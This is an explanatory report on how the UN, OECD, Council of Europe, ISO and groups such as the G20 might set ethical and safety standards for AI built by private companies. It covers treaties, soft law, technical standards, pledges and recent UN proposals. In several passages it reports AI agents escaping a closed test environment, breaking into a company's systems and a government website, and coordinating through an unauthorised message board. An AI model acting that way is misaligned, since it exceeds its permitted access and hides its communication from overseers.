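# Can international organisations set common ethical and safety standards for AI built by private companies?

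## How an international organisation reaches a private company

States create international organisations, such as the United Nations (UN) and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), usually by treaty, to deal with matters that cross their borders. Since 2019 several of these organisations have adopted standards for artificial intelligence (AI). In this field, a "standard" can be any agreed statement of what a system or an organisation should do, from a broad principle such as fairness to a precise technical requirement.

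Private companies build most advanced AI, and they are subject to national law, which for the most capable models means mainly the law of the United States and China. An international organisation's members are states, so it can seldom give a company an order, and it usually cannot fine one or take its product off the market. The European Union (EU) is the main exception, because its member states have given it the power to make laws that bind companies directly, such as the AI Act. Elsewhere, a parliament, a regulator, a purchasing department or the company's own board has to act on an international text before it changes what an engineer does.

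### The organisations

- The UN has 193 member states. Its General Assembly can recommend but not legislate, and its members have set up a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI.
- UNESCO is the UN's agency for education, science and culture. Its member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021.
- The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the UN's agency for telecommunications. It also writes technical standards, and companies can join that work alongside governments.
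- The OECD is a forum of 38 mostly wealthy countries that compare policies and agree common ones.
- The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 European states, separate from the EU. Countries outside Europe can join many of its treaties.
- The G7 is a club of seven large, wealthy democracies. It has no founding treaty and no permanent staff, and it works through joint statements.
- The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are standards bodies. Their members are national standards institutes, not governments, and the two share a committee on AI.

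### What the standards ask, and of whom

Ethical standards concern how a system treats people, including whether it is fair, protects their privacy and has human oversight. Safety standards concern whether it works without causing harm, and cover testing, security and incident reporting. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) addresses them in separate principles. One covers human rights, fairness, privacy and human oversight. The other covers robustness, security and safety, including ways to override or shut down a system that goes wrong.

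Ethics and safety overlap in practice. Oweke writes in *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?* that cancer-detection software trained on patients in rich countries misdiagnoses patients elsewhere because the training data left out darker skin and different patterns of disease. This is a failure of both fairness and safety. Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, names no product and gives no error rates, so the example explains how the harm arises but not how large it is.

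Standards also differ in whom they address. A developer builds an AI model, and a deployer, such as a bank or a hospital, uses an AI system. A developer can test a model before release and control what goes into its training. Only the deployer knows which patients or borrowers the system will be used to assess, and whether anyone checks the results. Many firms are both, since they build a product on another company's model.

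### Treaties

Governments negotiate a treaty, which binds the states that ratify it by completing their own approval procedure and formally confirming it. Each of these states then carries out the treaty through new or existing national laws, and those laws bind companies.

The Council of Europe (2024) opened the first binding international treaty on AI, a framework convention, for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Its parties must have measures on human dignity, transparency, accountability, equality, privacy and reliability. They must also have measures for managing risk, which should require, "where appropriate", tests before a system's first use and again after significant changes.

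Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, compared the published drafts and found that the early ones applied to AI activities by both public and private actors. The negotiators dropped that wording in the July 2023 draft and never restored it. The drafting sessions were confidential, so there is no public record of who pressed for the change.

Article 3 of the Council of Europe's AI convention, as adopted, requires a state to apply the whole treaty to its public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. Stoyanova explains that these private actors include firms under public contracts and procurement. For all other private activity, the state must "address risks and impacts", and it chooses and declares how it will do so. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* page records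 three such declarations. The EU will rely on its AI Act. Norway will apply the convention's principles and obligations to private actors. Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures", which it does not specify.

Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the convention to have limited effect, partly because it exempts most private-sector activity. This slightly overstates the exemption, since every party must address the private sector in some way, but Ukraine's declaration shows how little a government needs to promise. The convention also leaves out national defence and most research on systems not yet available for use, and it does not oblige states to apply it to activities that protect their national security.

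A company that breaks the national law faces whatever penalty that law sets, but a state that neglects the convention faces much weaker consequences. Each state must set up independent oversight at home and report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining. The conference can make recommendations and help to settle disputes, but it is neither a court nor a sanctioning authority, as Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) points out.

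None of this has started, because the convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories, including the United States, and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so all three required member ratifications are still missing. Until the convention enters into force, the signatories have only the general duty, which Portfolio draws from the law of treaties, not to defeat its purpose.

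### Recommendations

A recommendation is soft law, which states or companies are expected to follow although it does not legally bind them. The OECD can adopt binding Decisions, but for AI it chose a Recommendation, which it describes as a political commitment that governments are expected to do their best to meet.

More than 50 experts from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society developed the ideas behind the OECD recommendation on AI in four meetings between September 2018 and February 2019. A committee of government delegates turned their work into a draft, which ministers adopted in May 2019. Companies therefore had a say in the text, but governments made the decision. The recommendation "calls on all AI actors" to apply its principles, but it does not legally bind them. A company has a legal duty to follow a principle only if a government writes it into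 law. Governments face no penalty for not doing so, though an OECD committee reports periodically on members' progress.

Some recommendations are addressed directly to companies. The OECD describes its Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises as recommendations that governments jointly address to companies, and over 50 countries have adhered to the declaration that contains them. In February 2026 the OECD added *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, for companies that develop or use AI. It sets out six steps for a company: write responsible conduct into its policies, look for actual and possible harms, stop or reduce them, track the results, tell people what it has done, and help repair the damage.

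The six steps are voluntary, but a company that ignores the Guidelines may have to explain itself to a government-backed grievance body. OECD Watch's *OECD Guidelines* page describes the system of these bodies as a way to resolve disputes between companies and the people they harm. The bodies can mediate and publish their conclusions, but they cannot order a company to pay.

### Technical standards

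National standards institutes nominate experts to the committees that write ISO and IEC standards, then vote on the text. Many of these experts work for companies that will later have to meet the standards.

The standard is voluntary when it is published, and starts to bind companies when someone with leverage over them asks for it. A regulator may write it into a rule, or accept compliance with it as evidence that a company has met a rule. A buyer may put it in a tender, and an insurer may make it a condition of cover. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) counts public procurement under government's "power of the purse", which works through incentives, and distinguishes this from the "power of the pen", which works through legislation.

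The company or an outside auditor must then check whether the company meets the standard, a process called conformity assessment. Independent firms, not ISO itself, issue certificates for standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages its AI. A company that falls short can lose its certificate, and with it a contract or insurance. This can harm a business that sells mainly to hospitals or governments more than a fine would.

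A company also has to work out which standards matter. Faveri and colleagues report that firms are unsure which to follow, and they point to one dataset of more than 1,400 AI and AI-related standards and another of more than 200 American laws and regulations.

### Pledges

A company can also sign a pledge itself. The government hosting a summit, the G7 or the companies themselves may draft the text. The pledge covers only those who sign it, and it is usually not a contract, so nobody can sue for breach of contract. A company that breaks its pledge risks bad publicity and the distrust of governments it deals with. In some countries, including the United States, a consumer protection agency may also treat a broken public promise as deception. People disagree about whether these risks are enough to make companies keep their pledges.

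International organisations sometimes sign agreements directly with companies. Daws (2026) reported in October 2026 that the Council of Europe and Microsoft had signed an AI cooperation agreement in Strasbourg. The Council of Europe (2026) presents the agreement as a framework for promoting human rights in the age of AI. The agreement does not make Microsoft a party to the convention, which only states and the EU can join.

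### Identical rules, equivalent rules and mutual recognition

A company that sells in thirty countries would like to meet one set of requirements. Harmonisation means making different countries' requirements either identical, with the same test and pass mark everywhere, or equivalent, so that they differ but protect people equally well. For example, one country might require a large trial before sale, and another a smaller trial followed by close monitoring. Equivalence alone saves the company little, because it may still have to satisfy each country's regulator separately.

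Under mutual recognition, countries keep their own rules but accept each other's tests or approvals, so companies avoid a second round of checks. Medical devices are a partial example. Regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States can all use the report of a single audit of a manufacturer's quality system, though each still decides which devices to allow.

Faveri and colleagues effectively treat harmonisation and "interoperability", their preferred word for deliberate overlap between rules, as one concept. Harmonisation and mutual recognition are better kept apart when asking what an international organisation can achieve. Harmonisation requires legislators to agree on identical rules, which is slow and political, while mutual recognition requires regulators to trust one another's inspectors, which two countries can start working on without waiting for others.

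### An invented case: the hospital and the model

Suppose a public hospital buys software that flags likely cancers in photographs of skin. The vendor, a small local firm, made the software by adapting a general-purpose model that a foreign developer sells access to online. After six months, the doctors notice that the software misses melanomas on dark skin.

If the treaty is in force and the hospital's country has ratified it, the state must ensure that someone assesses the risks and that patients can complain, because the hospital is a public authority. The vendor works under a public contract and probably has the same duties. The developer probably does not, since it sells the same access to thousands of customers and acts on behalf of none of them. Its duties, like those of a private hospital, would depend on what the hospital's country declared about private actors. If the country made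 the same choice as Norway, it can impose duties on any company that sells there, but enforcing them is hard when the company has no office or assets in the country. The developer's own government may have signed the treaty without ratifying it.

The recommendation reaches the hospital more easily. The health ministry turns the OECD's principle of human oversight into a rule that a doctor must review every result. The hospital complies, but its busy doctors tend to accept an "all clear". The OECD also asks AI actors to give meaningful information about a system's limitations. That information would have helped more, because the hospital could have asked whose skin was in the training data. But the developer's government has issued this principle only as voluntary guidance, and the developer does not share the information. Patients could complain to the grievance body in the developer's country,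 if it has one, and might get mediation.

Much of the technical standard's effect depends on what the hospital writes in its tender. The hospital asked for a certificate, which the vendor had. The certificate shows that the vendor has procedures for managing risk, but the auditor never tested the software on local patients. The hospital could instead have demanded a test on its own patients, with a separate pass mark for each skin type, and refused to pay for software that failed. That gives it real power over the vendor but almost none over the developer, which would lose little if one small customer left. A national health service buying for every hospital would have a better chance of influencing the developer.

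Mutual recognition could make matters worse. If the local regulator had accepted an approval from the developer's country, it would have relied on tests in which nearly all the patients had light skin. The foreign regulator did its job properly and the results were accurate for the patients tested, but the local population is different.

The developer has also signed a pledge to test its frontier models, meaning its most capable ones, for their usefulness in making weapons or attacking computer networks, and it has done so. The pledge does not mention melanoma, and the hospital is not a party to it. It also does not require the developer to warn anyone before replacing the model with a newer version, which could invalidate the vendor's and the hospital's test results. The vendor needs a clause in its contract with the developer to guarantee that warning, and a small firm may not have the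 bargaining power to get one.

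## The case for a standard-setting body under the United Nations

The hospital in the invented case depended on a foreign developer over which its own government had little power. Supporters of a UN standard-setting body think almost every government is now in that position. The best known are António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General; Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI; Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway; and Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland.

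Guterres wants a common framework for managing risk, with independent oversight. Bengio wants governments to license the most capable models. Støre and Stubb want states to look into creating a new institution. These proposals rest on much the same reasoning: AI causes harm across borders, no state can prevent this alone, countries outside the rules can undercut the rest, and only a universal body gives a voice to everyone affected.

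### The argument

"AI does not stop at borders", Guterres said at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to The Statesman's *UN chief Guterres calls for Science-led global AI governance* (2026). That September, Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, told reporters that an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, had got into an Australian government website in June and accessed non-public files. The American company OpenAI had developed the agent, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days, according to Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*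 (2026).

In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, Bengio calls the threat one "that none can contain alone". A government can regulate the developers on its territory and decide which products companies may sell there. Neither power would have helped Australia much, because OpenAI is in California and people anywhere can reach a public website.

This part of the argument is weaker for the United States, whose laws bind OpenAI and most of its main rivals. A strict American law might have prevented the Australian break-in without the UN. But Australians cannot vote on American law, and it does not cover every capable developer. For example, Hugging Face used a Chinese model to help fight off the attack because it had fewer restrictions than comparable American models.

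Supporters also worry about countries that stay outside the rules. Suppose one country requires six months of outside testing before a model is released and another requires none. Developers in the stricter country lose time to their rivals, and its government comes under pressure to relax the rule. Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) quotes Guterres as saying that the world cannot afford "a race to the bottom on AI safety".

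To stop undercutting, however, an agreement needs only the countries where developers work or could easily move, not all 193 UN members. Guterres has said that the capacity to turn AI into a weapon lies with two countries and a limited number of companies. If the United States, China and a few others kept to one set of rules, most of the undercutting that matters today would stop.

The argument for including everyone is that people should have a say in rules that affect them. Guterres said in New Delhi that AI's future cannot be left to "a handful of countries" or "the whims of a few billionaires" (*Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*). Most of the world does not belong to the OECD or the G7.

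Who takes part also affects what the rules cover. Organisations and individuals made more than 1,500 written submissions before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. IT-Online reported that governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with skills, computing power and institutions) first, while most other groups put safety first. A body made up of companies, researchers and a few rich states would probably write standards that neglect what many governments want most.

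Bengio gives the most detail on what the rules should contain. Developers would have to show independent experts that a system is safe to train and deploy, report all security incidents, and carry liability insurance. He compares the proposed licence to those for medicine, aviation and nuclear energy, most of which national regulators issue. International agreements could likewise set the conditions for AI licences and each government could license its own developers, so his plan would not require a UN agency to approve each model.

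### How the UN got here

When Guterres mentioned AI in his first address to the General Assembly, in 2017, only two other leaders used the term. In September 2026 it came up in 128 of 194 statements, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

In 2023 Guterres set up a 39-member advisory body of company executives, officials and academics, which published its final report in September 2024. In *Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board's Report 'a Crucial Milestone'*, Guterres listed its recommendations: a scientific panel, a global dialogue, a fund, a network for building skills, an exchange for technical standards, a framework for data and a small AI office within the UN. None of these would be a regulator. The same month, UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology in which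 they committed to the panel and the dialogue.

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025, adopting Resolution 79/325 by consensus. But in February 2026 the appointment of the panel's 40 members went to a vote, and the Assembly approved them by 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. An open call had drawn more than 2,600 candidates. The members serve in a personal capacity and do not represent any government or company.

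The United Nations (2026) released the panel's preliminary report on 1 July 2026. The panel found that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI capabilities, and warned that clear evidence may arrive too late for governments to act on it. In a statement on the report, Bengio said that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. The panel's first full report is due in 2027, but it also publishes shorter briefs. One in September described how the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had coordinated through an unauthorised message board. It came out about two months after the attack, which is fast for a UN body. The panel can tell governments what happened and what the science supports, but it does not set standards.

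The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. More than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states took part, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026). In his opening speech, Guterres said that a patchwork of incompatible rules "raises costs, divides the world — and protects no one". He asked for "common baselines for frontier systems" and common methods of evaluating risk (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*).

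Guterres also called for a pledge on child safety, though it would have the same weaknesses as any other pledge. Companies would test any system that children can reach, with independent oversight, and connect a child in distress to human support. They would also stop their systems from producing sexual images of children, and detect, report and remove any such images.

The Dialogue could not adopt any of this. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page describes its mandate as discussing cooperation and sharing experience. The Geneva meeting therefore produced no common test, no threshold and no duty for any company. The Dialogue meets again in New York in May 2027. Supporters value it because it gives states that had no part in earlier talks a regular place to raise their concerns. That is a real gain for those states, but it falls far short of setting standards.

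Another body, the AI for Good Global Commission, began work in Geneva that week. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes its launch by Rwanda's president Paul Kagame, Salesforce chief executive Marc Benioff and ITU head Doreen Bogdan-Martin. The commission's more than 40 members include heads of state, UN leaders and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese firm ZTE, but not the American or Chinese governments.

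The commission cannot make rules. Its task is to widen access to AI, build trust and narrow digital divides. It is modelled on the Broadband Commission, which the ITU and UNESCO set up in 2010 to promote internet access. After 15 years of that body's advocacy, about a quarter of the world's population is still offline. Critics complained in an open letter that the new commission has no members from civil society or academia. Sonia Livingstone, a child safety expert at the London School of Economics who signed the letter, argued that groups working with vulnerable people are the first to hear from people harmed by AI. The complaint is awkward for supporters of a UN body, because they base much of their case on giving a voice to the people affected.

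### The Call for Control

Støre and Stubb launched their appeal on 21 September 2026. Støre told the Norwegian newspaper VG that they were responding to concerns voiced by people in the AI companies, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). In the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), Stubb says that countries can compete over AI, cooperate or withdraw, and that they should cooperate.

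The appeal is less than a page long. In the text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the leaders make three requests:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation, by qualified evaluators with enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should develop and coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They should also make sure that countries in all regions have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
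- UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution". It would be able to set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed".

The leaders call for "mandatory" testing, but they ask companies to put it into their own protocols and do not say that any government will require it. A company could make testing mandatory for its own staff and later reverse that decision. Only national laws could make testing a legal duty, and none of the signatories governs the United States or China.

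The leaders' most ambitious request is for UN members to "explore" an institution, which stops short of creating one. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* describes a body that would set binding standards and carry out checks, but the leaders did not write that. To "enable" verification could mean sending inspectors into a laboratory, keeping a list of approved testers, or giving governments a place to compare results.

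Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries signed at the launch. The countries are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, as did Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. The group extends beyond the usual European allies, but it is about a tenth of the UN's membership and includes no Latin American country.

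Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted that the United States, China, Britain and France were not on the list. Russia was also absent, so the list included none of the five permanent members of the Security Council. This does not necessarily mean that Britain and France disagreed, since both spoke in favour of common international rules two days later. The absence of the United States and China matters more, because they have the most legal power over the companies. Other leaders can still join the Call.

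The leaders do not say which abilities would count as a threshold, who would test for them or whether a company would have to report the results. These questions would have to be settled before any such institution could start work. A threshold might be the ability to break into computer networks, to help make a biological weapon or to improve AI without human help, and each would need its own test. If companies had no duty to report results, the institution might learn that a model had crossed a threshold only after its release.

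States would meet when a model crossed a threshold, but the leaders do not say whether the meeting could delay the model's release or only discuss it. They also do not mention a budget or staff. Independent testing of frontier models requires expensive computing power and experts whom the companies also want to hire, so the institution's ability to check anything itself would depend largely on its funding.

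Vague wording probably made the Call easier to sign. Guterres welcomed it the same day. Støre has compared the institution he wants to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, but the text he and the others signed could also describe a much weaker institution.

### The Security Council takes up frontier AI

The Security Council has the strongest legal powers of any UN body. It has 15 members and can make decisions that bind every UN member state. Any of its five permanent members can veto a decision.

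The Council discussed AI in 2023, 2024 and 2025, and on 23 September 2026 it held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France, which held the presidency that month, convened the meeting as a briefing, where members hear invited speakers and then state their own positions. The speakers included Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. Bengio asked for "a common definition of AI incidents and a shared reporting mechanism", and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic also asked for common tests and incident reporting.

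Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, urged countries to write rules together within the UN framework and to build a global mechanism for governing AI. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026) also reports that Russia's deputy ambassador said each state should set its own controls, and that international dialogue should be between governments and by consensus. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better regulatory frameworks, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, while the American speaker opposed any global regulatory scheme.

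Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that governments cannot "outsource to private companies the first duty of government", which is to protect people. In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he spoke of working towards "a single set of global principles and standards" when describing Britain's plans for its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. A government can therefore want global standards without wanting the UN to write them.

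The meeting brought the risks of frontier AI before the one UN body that could impose rules on every state. That body is unlikely to do so soon, because the United States and Russia, which can both veto its decisions, said that countries should keep control of their own AI rules.

### Guterres's call in Barbados

Two months later, the UN and the government of Barbados held the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety. Arab News reported that on 23 November Guterres asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risk "within the next year", with "independent and credible oversight". He wanted the framework to include every country and to be based on principles.

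By the end of the day, the request had become more modest. Guterres told reporters that the summit was calling on member states "to begin discussions" on such a framework, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Governments could do that by holding one meeting, whereas a framework within a year would mean a finished text by November 2027. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so he will not be there to press them, but he said he would advise his successor, not yet chosen at the time of the summit, to make AI a priority.

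The framework that the UN secretary-general described falls short of a global regulator. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that he did not assume one model would suit every country. He spoke of comparable assessments, common terms, shared lessons from serious incidents and more ability to test systems in local conditions. Amandeep Singh Gill, his envoy for technology, said the framework should help each country develop its own ways of assessing and managing risk. According to Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi”*, the summit did not aim to produce a treaty or binding rules.

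This is closer to equivalence, in the sense used earlier, than to identical rules. Each country would decide what to allow but would describe and measure the risks in a way other countries could understand. This approach requires much less of governments than Bengio's licences do.

### Can 193 states agree?

Some of the UN's own officials doubt that countries can agree on common rules for AI. At a summit in Geneva in the week of the Dialogue, someone asked Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, how the UN could give poorer countries real power over AI's rules. According to Stokel-Walker, she answered that the UN is the sum of 193 member states and that finding agreement among them is "almost impossible". Tomas Lamanauskas, the deputy head of the ITU, went further on another panel, saying that binding global frameworks are essentially unachievable in the current political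 climate. He said this leaves national rules that companies apply worldwide and company policies that cover users wherever they live.

At the Dialogue, the European Union, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI to rest on international human rights law. EJIL: Talk! found that the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries, did not mention human rights in its statement, and neither did Japan or Türkiye. The omission does not prove that they reject human rights, but it suggests that the UN would struggle to write a detailed ethical standard that all these governments would accept.

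The General Assembly does not need unanimity. It appointed the scientific panel by 117 votes to 2, over American opposition, and a large majority could adopt a set of AI standards in the same way. A vote was enough to create the panel because a panel needs only members and a budget. A resolution on standards would be a recommendation, so it could not make the United States regulate OpenAI.

Supporters reply that the UN can start with something smaller. In Barbados, Guterres suggested that countries first agree on shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for independent oversight, according to Head Topics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework*. The UN could also start with incident reports, since Bengio, Guterres and the leaders who signed the Call all want them.

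Tests and reports are easier to agree on because they depend less on shared values. Two governments can disagree about privacy or free speech and still use the same test of whether a model can break into a computer network. Each government could still decide how to respond to the result. That should make the idea more acceptable to Russia, which wants national control, and to the United States, which told the Council that countries should share best practices.

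The Australian case shows what a reporting system might add. The agent got into the government website in June, and Albanese told reporters about it on 23 September. Between those dates, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. If governments had agreed on what counts as an AI incident and how soon to report one, others might have had time to check their own systems. This assumes that someone noticed the Australian break-in promptly and was willing to admit it. Without a legal duty to report, the system would depend heavily on that willingness.

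Starting small also postpones the hardest question, which is what to do when a model does badly on the test. If each government decides that alone, a developer can still release the model from a country whose government allows it, and the undercutting that supporters fear continues. Shared tests would at least expose the undercutting, because other governments would know that the model had failed. They could then keep it off their own markets, although agents running on it could still reach websites in their countries.

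Another criticism is that UN talks distract governments from using the powers they already have. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, said of the Call for Control that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce existing European and computer intrusion laws, with prison sentences or fines in the billions. Governments can do this while they negotiate at the UN, and the Call's supporters do not ask anyone to wait. Still, enforcement by the EU and the United States would do little to address the complaint that most countries have no say.

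Those countries also need people who can use what the UN might produce. Gill said in Barbados that high-income countries have about 500 teams able to respond to AI incidents, while low-income countries have six. A government without such a team can do little with a warning about a dangerous model. The UN has made some progress here without settling the arguments about regulation. Its network for building AI skills grew from just over 20 centres in July to 27 in five regions by November. Guterres has also proposed a global fund to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power. In July he called public investment in developing countries' AI capacity "a rounding error" compared with the nearly half a trillion dollars that private investors had put into AI infrastructure the year before.

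## The case for technical bodies and smaller groups of states

Many people who want common standards share Baerbock's doubt that 193 governments can agree on them. They would give the work to standards bodies such as ISO, or to smaller groups such as the OECD, the G7 and the G20, and have companies take part. OpenAI has published the most detailed plan of this kind. Anthropic's chief executive, the British government and a former OECD chief of staff want some of the same things but disagree with OpenAI about who should lead and how much should be compulsory.

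### Why a smaller group might do better

In a smaller group, fewer governments can delay an agreement. The OECD adopted its recommendation on AI about eight months after its first expert meeting on the subject. Within weeks, the G20, which includes China, India and Russia, endorsed principles drawn from it. The Council of Europe's treaty had not entered into force two years after it opened for signature. This comparison somewhat overstates the OECD's advantage, because a recommendation commits a government to much less than a treaty does.

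Soft law is also easier to revise. The OECD updated its AI recommendation in May 2024, partly to cover systems that generate text and images, and no parliament had to ratify the change. Standards bodies are slower, and a new ISO standard often takes about three years. But a technical committee can replace a test that no longer works without reopening the political agreement behind the standard.

Technical bodies also have more expertise. Diplomats negotiate most UN texts, and few of them have ever tested an AI model. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that study advanced models, employ people who have. Companies know still more about their own systems. OpenAI, for example, wants a standard for measuring how much of an AI company's research its AI does by itself. Writing one requires knowing which tasks the company gives its models, what records it keeps and where a person still checks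 the work. An outsider can suggest a measure, but may not know whether the company has the data for it.

Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make a technical version of the argument, in which laws define acceptable behaviour and technical standards define how a company demonstrates it. They propose a machine-readable label that would accompany an AI system across borders and report its bias, its energy use and the origin of its training data. The bias entry would need at least one overall measure of fairness and one for subgroups. Each government could then set its own pass mark for the same figures. The hospital in the invented case could have learned of the problem from the subgroup figure, if the vendor had tested the system on enough patients with dark skin.

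Wasi and colleagues expect buyers to spread the label without a treaty. Their precedent is the software bill of materials, a list of a program's components that became a standard demand after a US executive order and later purchasing rules. They are more cautious about a second precedent, ISO 27001, which helped companies comply with EU data protection law. ISO 27001 covers how a company manages information security, whereas an AI label has to describe how a model behaves, which can change when the model is given prompts that nobody tried during certification.

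### OpenAI's plan for American-led standards

OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* appeared on 21 September 2026, the day Støre and Stubb launched their Call for Control. The company wants the United States to lead other countries in writing technical standards for frontier models. It is particularly concerned with recursive self-improvement, its term for AI systems doing more of the work of developing their own successors. OpenAI says fully autonomous self-improvement is not happening today and that the company should not pursue it until it can do so safely.

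Under the plan described in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, would run the process with national industry bodies. The process would build on a network of safety institutes in Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the UK. The organisers would also consult academics, independent experts and developers, including developers of models that anyone can download.

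The standards could cover:

- how to measure progress towards self-improvement, and how much research AI does autonomously inside a company
- human oversight, including which automated research processes should trigger an immediate review by a person
- how to classify, track and report incidents, with common levels of severity.

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* reports that OpenAI wants secure channels for governments and critical infrastructure operators to warn one another of new vulnerabilities.

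None of this would bind a company directly. OpenAI wrote that the standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements", and that each government would decide whether to put them into law. Twelve days earlier, however, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, its head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), had asked Congress for mandatory regulation based on what a model can do, with independent assessment and incident reporting. He conceded that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules". Under his approach, national law would require companies to take common tests set by international standards.

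Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had made stronger proposals earlier in the year. In February he proposed a body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* describes a post in which he and his chief scientist said they wanted an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown. In July he suggested an American-led forum that would make the technology available to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules", as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. That condition would give the forum and whoever ran it considerable power, because a country that broke the rules could lose access to the best models. The September plan relies on governments choosing to adopt the standards, so they could join more easily but also ignore it more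 easily.

### What Altman and Amodei asked of the Security Council

Altman presented much of this plan to the Security Council on 23 September. According to IT之家's *OpenAI CEO 奥尔特曼联合国演讲*, he said common standards should establish whether a developer's safeguards are adequate and let countries compare evidence and verify compliance. He again left it to governments to decide what becomes law.

Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) lists three proposals by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The first was for narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. The second was for systems that let states assess frontier models and verify that others keep their commitments. The third was for common global tests for misuse and loss of control, with a duty to notify other countries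 of incidents that matter for global security.

The ban is probably the easiest of the three proposals to agree on, since the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention already outlaws the weapons. But that convention has no inspectors, and a new ban would have the same gap without the verification in Amodei's second proposal. dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026) presents all three as work for the Council. This puts Amodei closer than Altman to the supporters of a UN body.

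### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, whose members are 19 countries, the EU and the African Union, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) announced the plan on 30 November. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, also wants countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI.

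The G20's main attraction is that it includes the two main AI powers, the United States and China, as well as Brazil, India, Indonesia and South Africa. But it works by consensus, so either power could block the Compact or insist on vaguer wording. The G20 also has no permanent staff, and its declarations have no legal force. If leaders agree on "independent checks", another body will have to decide what to check and how.

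Britain will also ask others to accept principles before it has its own dedicated AI law. A parliamentary committee called for such a law in September, but Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

### Deciding what a body should do before what it should be

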